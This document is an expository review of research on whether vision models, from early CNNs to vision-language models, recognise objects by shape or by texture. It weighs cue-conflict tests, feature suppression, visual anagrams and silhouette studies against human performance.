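Individual people have shape-bias scores between 92% and 99%, and all three generators fall within that range. But the generators' mistakes resemble people's far less than people's mistakes resemble one another's. The shape-bias score is a poor guide to accuracy. Parti scored 92% for shape and got 58% of the unusual images right, while the smaller ViT scored 42% for shape and got 73% right. The larger ViT scored 87% for shape, but it was also trained on nearly 300 times as many images as the smaller one, so the increase can't be attributed to size or training data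 alone.

Jaini and colleagues proposed that noise explains much of the generators' preference for shape. Noise hides fine surface detail before it hides an object's overall form, so a model that learns to remove noise should rely more on form. To test this, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with similar noise added. Its shape-bias score rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they added noise to the test images too. In the second case, its accuracy on unusual images fell from 56% to 43%.

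The experiment shows that noise can produce a strong preference for shape, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Parti does not learn by removing noise. Low resolution may have contributed to Imagen's score, since the version tested works with images only 64 pixels wide, which would blur fine textures. But Stable Diffusion scored 93% with images 512 pixels wide, so a high score does not require small images.

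CLIP's two scores show that a network's results can depend on how researchers obtain its answers. Combining 80 phrasings per category instead of one raised CLIP's accuracy on unusual images but lowered its shape-bias score by 23 percentage points. A later study of CLIP-style models found no significant difference between 80 phrasings and either of two single phrasings, so the effect may depend on the exact wording.

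### Asking a model to look at texture

That later study, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025), mainly examined vision-language models that write their answers. The researchers showed each model the usual images with a lettered list of the sixteen categories and asked which option described the image best. Nineteen models followed the instructions well enough to get a score. Scores ranged from 48%, for OpenAI's GPT-4V, to 74%, for a version of InstructBLIP, with an average of about 62%. GPT-4V refused to answer for about a tenth of the images, although refusals don't affect the score. When the researchers asked for a short description instead, the average rose slightly to 64%, but more of the answers matched neither category.

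Nearly all of these models rely on shape more than the early CNNs did. The researchers suggest that language is part of the reason, but their comparison only weakly supports this. They compared eleven models with the image networks inside them, most of which were versions of CLIP. Adding the language model raised the shape-bias score in five cases and lowered it in six, with changes ranging from a fall of 9.5 percentage points to a rise of 7.4. Only four of the changes were statistically significant. Most of the preference for shape therefore seems to come from the image network, and the language model can shift it in either direction.

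Larger CLIP-style image networks don't always rely more on shape than smaller ones. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* reports a significantly lower shape score for a model with 8 billion weights than for a related one with 5 billion, although the larger model was more accurate. CLIP models built on CNNs also scored well below those built on ViTs.

The language model does affect how decisive the answer is. In three models that could be examined more closely, it put almost all of its probability on one option. Different prompts could change the answer, which suggests that the image network passed on information about both cues and that a missing cue doesn't explain this near-certainty. In one of these models, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture categories were the top two options for only 17.7% of images. The second choice was usually an unrelated category.

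To test how much prompts could change the answers, Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to "identify the primary shape in the image", or the primary texture. They also had another language model write new prompts and revise them based on the resulting scores. With a neutral question, InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape-bias score of 68%. The most effective prompts lowered it to 49% or raised it to 72%, while the answers matched one of the two cues about as often as before. These figures may somewhat overstate the effect of prompting, because the search for prompts used the same images as the test.

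Instructions also have a limited effect on people. When Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore shape and name the texture, their average shape score fell only from 96% to about 70%. When they told another ten to ignore texture, the score was almost the same as with neutral instructions, which suggests that people use shape by default.

Changing the image affects a model's shape bias much more than changing the prompt does. When Gavrikov and colleagues cut the images into 28-pixel squares and shuffled them, InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias fell to 6%. When they added noise instead, it rose to 92%. But each change removes much of the information about either shape or texture, and the models also recognised fewer images correctly.

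Most of these scores come from the same images and formula, so large differences, such as 22% for ResNet-50 and 87% for the largest ViT, are meaningful. Small differences between studies are less reliable because testing methods vary. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels that researchers pool into sixteen, while vision-language models read the sixteen options in a list. Children had more time than adults and saw fewer images. The most reliable comparisons come from experiments that keep the method fixed and change one thing, such as training ResNet-50 on stylised photographs instead of ordinary ones.

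GPT-4V and the other vision-language models in the study date mainly from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores don't describe current models. A more recent paper, *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), tested seven models on a different conflict. The models saw a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written over it and had to name the animal. Six answered "Dog" in all 50 trials, in both English and Chinese. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "Cat" in 12 of its 50 English trials and never in Chinese. These models followed the written word over the drawing, but the drawing had no dog texture, so the result can't be converted into a shape-bias score.

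## Is the texture preference a product of the test?

The preference for texture in early CNNs was measured on highly artificial images. Burgert and colleagues argue that the test pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. The style transfer used to make the images copies colours and contours as well as texture. The texture covers the background as well as the object, and a CNN adds up evidence from the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape when they were unsure.

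Burgert and colleagues also object to the idea behind the test. A network may follow texture in a conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, and still be able to recognise an ordinary photograph without it. They therefore distinguish preference, the cue a network follows when two cues disagree, from reliance, how much its accuracy depends on a cue.

### Taking texture out of the background

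Researchers can easily test the objection about backgrounds by changing the images and keeping the same network. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, took the original cue-conflict images and painted everything outside the object white. The shape-bias score of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 21% to 66%. When they also shrank the object to half its width, which halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its textured area, the score reached 88%. However, the network also recognised fewer of the shrunken images by either shape or texture.

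Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested models on a version of the dax task. With unaltered images, the models showed an even stronger texture bias than the original experiment had found. When they gradually faded the background texture to white, shape bias increased in every model they tested.

Background texture therefore explains much of the low score, but probably not all of it. A white background also makes the object's outline clearer, so masking strengthens the shape cue as well as weakening the texture cue. Even with masking, the score of 66% is far below the 96% that people scored on the original images. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a texture preference even when they cut the textures to an object's silhouette. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, which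 style transfer keeps and a filled silhouette lacks.

They also trained small CNNs on artificial images containing simple shapes, textures and coloured circles. When two features conflicted, the networks tended to follow the one that covered more pixels. Swapping the features' sizes reversed the preference. When size was controlled, the networks did not consistently favour shape, texture or colour.

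The objection about icons is harder to assess. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment with people, but none of their images contained a conflict, so the experiment can't show how people would have answered the original test without icons. With or without icons, people may have chosen shape simply because they often couldn't identify the texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both categories in the original images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%.

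### Removing one cue at a time

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues used feature suppression, which weakens one cue in an ordinary photograph and measures how far accuracy falls. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of sixteen everyday categories, and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they shuffled a 3-by-3 grid of tiles.
- To disrupt local shape as well, they shuffled a 6-by-6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
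- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weight of neighbour q for pixel p is:

w(p, q) = exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−‖I(p) − I(q)‖² / 2σ_c²)

The first factor gives more weight to nearby pixels, and the second gives more weight to pixels whose colour I is similar. The constants σₛ and σ_c set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with colour difference. The filter smooths fur or brick but blurs strong edges less, because pixels on opposite sides of an edge differ in colour.

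Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each, and no one saw two versions of the same photograph. The table shows retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
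| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP's ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The fall to 28% is hard to reconcile with a network that relies almost entirely on texture, because shuffling the tiles leaves most of the texture intact. It also doesn't show that the network uses whole outlines. Disrupting only global shape reduced the standard ResNet-50's performance about as much as weakening the texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. They suggest that the original experiment may have detected this reliance, since its textures contained pieces of objects.

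The same ResNet-50 design retained 62% after modern training, so the weakness doesn't come from the architecture alone. But modern training often includes augmentations that cover or replace parts of images, which the researchers acknowledge may prepare a network for shuffled tiles.

The 28% also depends partly on the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 0.5. Counting the network's top answer instead raised the figure to 36%. The edges between tiles also lower accuracy. In a separate test with an 8-by-8 grid, drawing the tile edges over an unshuffled photograph reduced the standard network's retained accuracy to 54%, while shuffling the tiles reduced it to 7%. The edges therefore explain only part of the drop, but they make the effect of losing local shape look larger than it is.

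The photographs may also have been unusually easy, because a ResNet-50 had classified most of them with high confidence. In a test with all 1,000 ImageNet labels, a ResNet-50 retained an average of 62% per class with weakened texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Texture seems to matter more when a network has to separate similar categories, but local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall.

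### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Feature suppression doesn't require images that combine two categories, so it also works where a cue conflict would make little sense, such as on microscope slides. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three fields and compared how much accuracy the models lost under suppression.

Networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Networks for medical images tended to depend on colour, although the results varied. Texture mattered moderately for tissue slides and blood cells but little for retinal scans and skin lesions. Removing colour could not affect chest X-rays, which are already grey. Networks for satellite and aerial images depended heavily on texture and also on colour, probably because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above.

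The architecture was the same throughout, so the differences support the explanation based on training data. Networks trained on satellite images relied somewhat more on shape and less on texture and colour if they had first been trained on ImageNet than if they were trained from scratch. Evidently, a preference learned on one set of images can persist when training continues on another.

### Did the two alterations do equal damage?

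Comparing accuracy losses is fair only if the alterations are equally severe. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the bilateral filter removed about half of the fine detail, while shuffling the 6-by-6 grid removed 80% to 85% of the edge structure. They acknowledge that suppression reduces a cue without eliminating it and can introduce artefacts.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that these measures aren't on the same scale. Shifting a photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowers its edge scores, although anyone can still recognise the object. They therefore tried to measure how much information about the category each alteration destroys.

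Their method converts each image into a list of numbers describing patterns at several scales and positions, without using the networks under test. It then finds combinations of these numbers that separate the sixteen categories in the unaltered photographs. J is the spread between category averages divided by the spread of images within categories, so a high J means the categories are well separated. The damage score for an alteration is:

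damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.2, for example, the damage is 0.4. The researchers blurred images to weaken texture and bent them with grid distortion to disrupt shape, applying each at many strengths. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from grid distortion. They conclude that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

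The result contradicts Burgert's conclusion, but the two studies used different alterations. Even before Jiang and colleagues matched the damage, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under a typical blur and 72% under a typical distortion, so part of the reversal must come from replacing Burgert's bilateral filter and shuffled tiles. Ordinary blur softens edges as well as texture, so some of the loss Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may be a loss of local shape. Grid distortion can bend an object while leaving an ear or wheel recognisable.

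The damage score has a weakness too. The researchers chose the combinations that best separated 800 photographs, using up to 512 dimensions, and then measured the separation on the same photographs. This probably makes the originals look better separated than new photographs would, so the score may partly reflect how much an alteration changes an image in general. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks and measurements they used. Their study shows that Burgert's ranking of shape above texture depends on how researchers weaken each cue, but it doesn't establish that texture ranks above shape.

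### What a single percentage hides

Kim and colleagues criticise both the images and the scoring in the original test. Some images hardly show one of their two cues; in one that combines a keyboard's shape with elephant skin, the keyboard is unrecognisable. They also found that, across categories, networks' success with the shape cue tracked their success with edge drawings but not with silhouettes, so the test seems to measure local contours better than global shape.

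Another problem is that the shape-bias score is a ratio, so it doesn't reflect how many images a network recognises. *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* (2024) gives the extreme case of a network that scores 100% with one correct shape answer and no texture answers. The score can therefore rise because a network has got worse at recognising texture, even if it has got no better at recognising shape.

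Restricting the possible answers can hide failures as well. Suppose a network's first choice for an image is rabbit and its second is cat. Rabbit is not among the test's sixteen categories, so the test records cat. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the ImageNet labels, CNNs named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, compared with 20% and 30% under the restriction.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, tests shape and texture separately. Its shape images reduce an object to white contours on black, and its texture images rearrange patches from inside the object, avoiding the outline. Ten categories, such as hourglass and iPod, test shape, and ten others, such as strawberry and cheetah, test texture. The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels. If the correct labels for three images come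 1st, 2nd and 100th, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50.

The new test changes the ranking of networks considerably. All four in this table are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet:

| Training | Shape-bias score on the original images | Shape recognition | Texture recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary and stylised photographs | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Strong augmentation, including blended photographs | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
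| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network ranks far above the others for shape on the original test, but recognises shapes worst on the new one. Augmentation raised recognition of both shape and texture but hardly changed the score on the original test. Swin, a ViT that first combines information from nearby patches, ranks above the standard ViT for shape on the new test but below it on the original.

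The standard ResNet-50 recognises objects about equally well from shape and from texture, which casts doubt on the idea that it can barely use shape. But this result doesn't show which cue the model would follow if the two conflicted, because none of the test images contain conflicting cues. The model's relative accuracy on the two cues also depends on which categories are tested, since an hourglass may be easier to recognise from its contours than a strawberry is from its surface. When the researchers used categories with less distinctive shapes and textures, the expected effects of training mostly disappeared.

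Kim and colleagues validated their test partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised the shape preference it measured. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the methods work as intended. Separate scores for shape and texture are useful even if they don't, because the scores show whether a network has become better at using one cue or worse at using the other.

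### Striped squares and dotted circles

Ali Kayyam defends the original conclusion in *CNNs Don't See Shape* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Kayyam agrees that background texture confounds the original test, but criticises Burgert's alternative because suppression leaves some of each cue in the image. These two criticisms led to a simpler experiment in which both kinds of test could use the same objects.

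The training images measured 28 by 28 pixels and showed either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots. Size and position varied at random, so a network could solve the task using shape or texture but not location. Kayyam trained several kinds of network from scratch, without augmentation, and repeated each experiment ten times. Kayyam then tested the networks on objects with the same textures as in training, objects with the textures swapped, shapes without their textures, and textures covering the whole image.

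Every kind of network did almost perfectly when shapes had their usual textures. When the textures were swapped, accuracy scored by shape collapsed because the networks followed texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so both the conflict and suppression tests showed a preference for texture. In the accompanying paper, *Position*, Kayyam attributes most evidence for a shape bias to local contour fragments, which a network can use without representing how an object's parts fit together.

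The experiment shows that networks can prefer texture even when it stays inside the object and shape predicts the label equally well. But texture may have been easier to learn, because stripes or dots fill the object, while a small square and a small circle differ in a few pixels along the edge. Wolff and Wolff also trained networks on simple artificial images, and found that the networks' preference changed when the features changed size. Kayyam's texture-only images also contained more texture than the training images, which may have made that test easier.

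Kayyam concludes that the texture bias comes from the architecture of CNNs and that more data or augmentation will not fix it. This is less convincing because the comparison networks also did better with texture alone. They included a ViT and a multilayer perceptron, which connects every input to every unit in each layer and has no convolutional filters, so convolution can't be necessary for the preference. A modified CNN that keeps only its strongest responses relied more on shape, which shows that design can matter, but the improvement did not carry over to textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

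### Why preference and reliance can differ

A network can depend on local shape to recognise ordinary photographs and still classify by texture when the two conflict, without changing how it weighs them. Suppose a network adds up points for each category, using invented numbers. In a photograph of a cat, local shape gives cat 3 points and fur gives it 2, while chance resemblances give the strongest competing category 2.5. Without local shape, cat would lose by 2 points to 2.5. In a conflict image, cat still gets 3 points from local shape, but elephant gets 2 from the elephant skin on the cat's body and 2 more from the same skin across the background, so elephant wins by 4 points to 3.

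| Image | Points for cat | Points for strongest rival | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 5 | 2.5 | Cat |
| Texture removed | 3 | 2.5 | Cat |
| Local shape removed | 2 | 2.5 | Another category |
| Cat shape with elephant skin everywhere | 3 | 4 | Elephant |
| The same image with the background masked | 3 | 2.5 | Cat |

Here the network depends more on local shape than on texture, but it classifies by texture when there is enough of it. Masking the background reverses the answer, as it did for many of Wolff and Wolff's images. Real networks don't combine evidence this simply, and some of the points for elephant might come from folds or other local shapes in the skin. Still, the example shows that Geirhos's and Burgert's measurements can both be correct.

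Researchers still dispute how much texture matters in ordinary photographs. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) reports that accuracy on ImageNet photographs differed by up to 66% depending on whether an image contained the texture that a network associated with its category. However, the study identified an image's texture by comparing the network's predictions for the photograph with its predictions for pure textures. A misclassified photograph would therefore tend to count as having the wrong texture, so part of the difference comes from the method. People shown four possible textures agreed with the method's choice 61% of the time, against 25% by chance.

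Researchers could narrow the disagreement between Burgert and Jiang by applying all of their alterations to the same networks and measuring the damage on photographs not used to set the scale. So far, the evidence indicates that the original test exaggerated the texture preference of ImageNet-trained CNNs, but that texture can still outweigh shape when the background is plain. No study has shown that standard CNNs depend on shape as people do.

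Burgert and Kayyam disagree less about shape than the titles of their papers suggest. Burgert's evidence concerns local shape, and Kayyam accepts that CNNs use fragments of contour. Both accounts would be consistent with a network that recognises a dog from an ear and a muzzle, wherever they appear in the image.

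## Do vision models recognise whole shapes?

A network that labels an image of a cat with elephant skin as "cat" may have recognised only the ears. The shape-bias score can't show whether it used the whole animal, so researchers have tested networks on objects with rearranged parts.

### Glass animals and rearranged outlines

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested two early CNNs trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and VGG-19. They first filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball or a camel with zebra stripes. VGG-19's top answer matched the shape for five images and the texture for four. Most of its other answers matched neither. For example, its top three answers for an airplane with otter fur were hatchet, nail and hook.

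The network's five best guesses included the right shape for 7 of 20 man-made objects but only 1 of 20 animals. One possible reason is that an animal's outline changes with its pose, while its fur stays much the same. Another is that man-made objects have more distinctive local shapes, which a network could use without recognising the whole.

The researchers then removed the misleading textures by using 40 simple outline drawings and photographs of 20 glass figurines, all of which people could name easily. Neither network's top answer was right for any of them. VGG-19 classified a glass goose as a web site, and it ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 of the outlines, probably because the drawings were thin black lines on white. It ranked "grand piano" second for one glass piano but failed on five others with much the same overall shape, so that ranking probably depended on a local detail.

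The networks could have learned something about whole shapes and still failed these tests, because the images were so unlike ordinary photographs. Baker and colleagues also noted that a network might encode shape but give more weight to other cues. The networks did recognise some plain silhouettes, so it remained unclear what information they were using.

The last experiment tested this by disrupting the overall shape and keeping the local features. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as they had for the intact shapes. When the researchers altered the local contours and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks no longer classified the images accurately.

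People don't always need the overall arrangement of an object's parts either. They recognised Burgert's photographs almost as well when the images were cut into large tiles and shuffled, presumably because the tiles still showed eyes, fur and paws. Arrangement matters most when an image contains little besides an outline.

In 2022 Baker and James Elder published a similar comparison using objects they called Frankensteins. In Gadget's *Even smartest AI can’t match human eye*, Elder describes these as objects taken apart and put back together wrongly, so that the right features are in the wrong places. The Frankensteins confused people but not the CNNs. Changes to training and architecture meant to make the networks more brain-like did not make them sensitive to how features are arranged, and no network accurately predicted people's answers to individual images. Elder suspects networks would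 need to learn a wider range of tasks than naming objects.

### Sixteen pieces, two animals

If a network still recognises an object after its parts are rearranged, the parts were enough to identify it. But the network might also be able to use the arrangement when the parts are not enough. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of images made from the same sixteen square pieces. For instance, the pieces form a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other.

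To make the images, the researchers used a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. At each step, they had the generator estimate the noise once for each animal and combined the two estimates:

ε = ε(z, "wolf") + Π⁻¹[ε(Π(z), "elephant")]

Here z is the unfinished image, Π rearranges its pieces, and Π⁻¹ puts the second estimate back into the original order. Each step therefore makes the image look more like a wolf in one arrangement and more like an elephant in the other. The prompts specified simple black paint on a grey background, which kept the style the same for all the animals.

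The test has 72 pairs and nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The configural shape score is the share of pairs for which a model names both animals correctly. Random guessing would succeed for 1 pair in 81, about 1.2%. A network that ignored the arrangement would give both images the same answer and score zero, even if that answer was always right for one of them.

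Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Trained on | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labelled images | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 23.6% |
| DINOv2, base size | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP, giant size | Images with captions | 77.8% |

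The best models came close to the human score. People saw each image for 750 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then chose one of nine icons.

Requiring both answers to be right makes differences between models look larger. If mistakes on the two images were independent, the ViT's score of 23.6% would mean that it named about 49% of individual images correctly, and SigLIP's 77.8% would mean about 88%. Guessing would give 11%, so the label-trained ViT still did much better than chance.

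The ViT and SigLIP have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0%, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model uses arrangement. But the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. SigLIP learned from different images as well as from captions, and it classified each picture by comparing it with category names, while the researchers pooled the ViT's ImageNet labels into the nine animals. Models trained on pictures from the web may also have seen more paintings. Doshi and colleagues argue that the painted style is unlikely to be the main problem, because even low-scoring models could recognise single images from the test.

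The small number of pairs doesn't seem to have affected the ranking either. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the models' new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones.

A network might also identify the animals from new patterns created where the rearranged pieces meet. But the BagNets, which use only small patches, scored just 1.4% to 5.5%, although they classified 41% to 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Tiny details at the joins therefore can't explain the high scores.

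But this check doesn't rule out that a model relies on larger parts spanning two or more pieces. Each piece is 64 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image, while the largest BagNet patch is 33 pixels wide. If four neighbouring pieces form a wolf's head, a model could recognise the wolf from the head and ignore the legs and tail. A high score therefore shows that a model uses the arrangement of neighbouring pieces, but not necessarily the whole outline.

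The test has an advantage over the Frankensteins, which Baker and Elder made by cutting silhouettes across the middle, flipping the lower half and rejoining the halves. Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical object hardly changes it, and that plain silhouettes can hide small differences in arrangement.

### More shape answers without better use of arrangement

Training on stylised images raises a network's shape bias, but Doshi and colleagues found that it had little or no effect on the configural shape score of AlexNet, VGG-16 or ResNet-50. Stronger adversarial training likewise led ResNet-50 to give more shape answers without improving its performance on the anagrams. Keeping only the strongest responses in each layer also raised shape bias but not the configural score.

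Across all 86 models, the two scores correlated at 0.64, so each accounted for about 41% of the variation in the other. For this comparison, the researchers used a version of the shape-bias score that also reflects how many shapes a model recognises. The gap between the measures therefore can't come just from models that gave a few shape answers and failed on everything else.

Networks trained on stylised images had probably switched from texture to small pieces of contour. Maps of the image regions that most affected a stylised ResNet-50's answers often highlighted small, textured fragments. Removing the background texture from the test images can't have taught ordinary networks anything about shape, yet it raised their shape-bias scores about as much as stylised training did.

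The configural score also correlated more strongly with other abilities than shape bias did. The correlation with accuracy on noisy images was 0.81 for the configural score and 0.62 for shape bias. For reliance on the object instead of the background, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.32. Large and varied training data could improve both the configural score and robustness, so these results don't show that using the arrangement of parts makes a model more robust.

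### Blocking nearby and distant patches

A ViT can combine information from different patches only through attention, so researchers can block particular connections and see what the model loses. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2, which divides an image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. Each of the sixteen pieces of an anagram is more than four patches wide.

In one version of the experiment, each patch could use information only from patches within one or two steps of it, counting horizontally and vertically. In the other, it could use information only from patches farther away. The researchers applied these limits to one layer at a time, without retraining the model. The class token could still draw on every patch.

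Letting patches attend only to their close neighbours sharply lowered DINOv2's configural score and substantially changed its class token, especially when the limit applied to a middle layer. Blocking attention to close neighbours had little or no effect. The label-trained ViT depended less on distant patches than DINOv2 did.

The researchers conclude that connections beyond two patches are both necessary and sufficient for the model's performance. The experiment is stronger evidence that they are necessary than that they are sufficient, because the other layers could still combine nearby information when one layer had no access to neighbouring patches.

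The two limits also remove very different amounts of information. A patch in the middle of the image has only 13 of the 256 patches within two steps, counting itself, so restricting attention to those 13 removes about 95% of the patches, while blocking them removes about 5%. A fairer test would compare attention to 13 nearby patches with attention to 13 distant ones. "Distant" also starts only three patches away, or 42 pixels, which is less than the width of one anagram piece. The result shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond each patch's immediate neighbours, but not that it compares opposite ends of an animal.

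The researchers also limited attention to nearby patches, either in all the layers before a chosen point or in all the layers after it. For all four sizes of DINOv2, the final class token changed most when the middle layers could attend only to nearby patches. It therefore seems that early layers represent small regions and middle layers update those representations using the rest of the image.

A separate comparison of the models' representations showed that EVA-CLIP, the high-scoring model, moved from representing the pieces to representing the animal they formed. In its early layers, two images with the same pieces had more similar representations than two images of the same animal. In later layers this reversed, and by the end sharing the same pieces made no difference to the similarity. In ResNet-50, the low-scoring model, images with the same pieces remained the most similar throughout.

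How a ViT records position also matters. The standard design marks each patch's absolute position, while rotary encoding makes comparisons between patches depend on their relative positions. Label-trained ViTs with rotary encoding scored 51.4% on the anagrams and standard ones scored 23.6%, although other differences in training might have contributed. In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) report that high-scoring models preserve spatial relationships into their deeper layers, while their descriptions of each patch come to reflect the surrounding context.

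These results complicate Kayyam's claim that better use of shape requires new architectures that can combine information across the whole image. A standard ViT can already do that from its first layer, yet the label-trained version failed on more than three-quarters of the pairs. A model that can connect distant patches won't necessarily learn to use their arrangement.

### Outlines filled with crosses

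A larger study from September 2026 gave less favourable results than the anagram scores might suggest. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using 240 images from 48 everyday categories. They published the study in *iScience*, and dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* describes it.

The researchers altered the images to separate overall shape, internal details and texture. Some images showed only a black silhouette, some showed only a texture such as fur, and others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but removed the usual large outline. None of the networks fully reproduced people's pattern of successes and failures. When only the overall silhouette could identify an object, the networks consistently did worse than people.

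In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name them easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, chain mail or nematode worms. Models trained on both images and text generally had more human-like accuracy, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

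These findings can be consistent with the near-human anagram scores of some models trained with captions, because an anagram contains painted details that help to identify the animal once they are in the right arrangement, while a silhouette has only an outer edge. A model could be good at combining parts and still do poorly on silhouettes.

The crosses also form a recognisable pattern of their own, which conflicts with the cat's outline. Chain mail is one of ImageNet's labels, and a network that chooses it may have detected the outline but given the crosses more weight. The anagrams test whether a model can use arrangement when no other cue identifies the animal, while the crosses test whether it relies on the outline when another cue suggests a different label. As with shape and texture, a model can be capable of using a cue without preferring it.

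The silhouettes are harder to explain in this way because they contain no competing pattern. Networks can recognise some of them. In research by Gene Tang and Katherine Storrs, reported by Inside Government (2026), AI tools recognised a silhouette of a bear and an outline of a banana. This is compatible with the results of Kato and colleagues, who found that networks did worse than people, not that they always failed. The best current models can use the arrangement of parts, but the evidence doesn't show that they recognise objects from outlines alone as reliably as people do.

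### Broken contours and solid objects

To recognise an object from a broken outline, a person or network has to connect fragments that reveal little on their own. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on this task. The images showed objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels, and participants first saw highly fragmented black-and-white versions.

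The Ferra.ru news report *Учёные объяснили, почему человек лучше ИИ распознаёт объекты по фрагментам* appears to describe the same experiment. People remained accurate with as little as 35% of the contour visible, while networks often made mistakes or guessed. Only networks trained on huge image collections and adapted to the task came close to human accuracy. People also found it easier to combine fragments pointing in the same direction, and some networks that had learned a similar bias did better than others. The researchers concluded that people acquire this ability through experience.

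These results fit the anagram scores, since both suggest that some networks can learn to combine separate pieces. However, the networks needed special adaptation to recognise broken outlines, and training on the task could teach them a method they would not otherwise use. Their success therefore doesn't show how they recognise ordinary photographs.

Outlines also leave out much of what people normally use to perceive shape. A chair viewed from above may be hard to recognise from its outline, but its shading and internal edges still show how the seat and back fit together. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) examines this with 120,000 images of computer-modelled objects. Each object has the texture of something else and is shown from many viewpoints.

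*Three-dimensional shape cues* reports that when only the outer contour was available, five high-performing networks identified the shape in 35% of images and the texture in 27%. People identified the shape in 87% when told to name the shape, and the texture in 56% when told to name the texture. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks received no such instructions. But even the networks' combined total for shape and texture, 62%, was lower than people's score for shape alone.

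The networks' shape-bias score works out to about 56%, although they failed to identify the shape in about two-thirds of the images.

### Do similarities to the brain show that networks recognise wholes?

Networks can predict activity in people's visual cortex, and Konkle and Alvarez found that even a network trained without labels can do so. But parts of the visual cortex may carry little information about how features are arranged, so a network could predict activity there without recognising objects by their overall shape, as people do.

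In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner compared photographs of objects with artificial images that contained similar visual features in scrambled positions. People are very sensitive to this scrambling. Activity in brain regions that respond to particular object categories distinguished one category from another, but it did not distinguish the originals from the scrambled versions. CNNs trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to how the features were arranged.

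A network could therefore match activity in these regions because both represent which features are present, regardless of where they are. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) extends this argument to networks' similarity to human visual processing more generally. It also notes that making networks more accurate at recognising objects doesn't reliably improve their predictions of brain activity.

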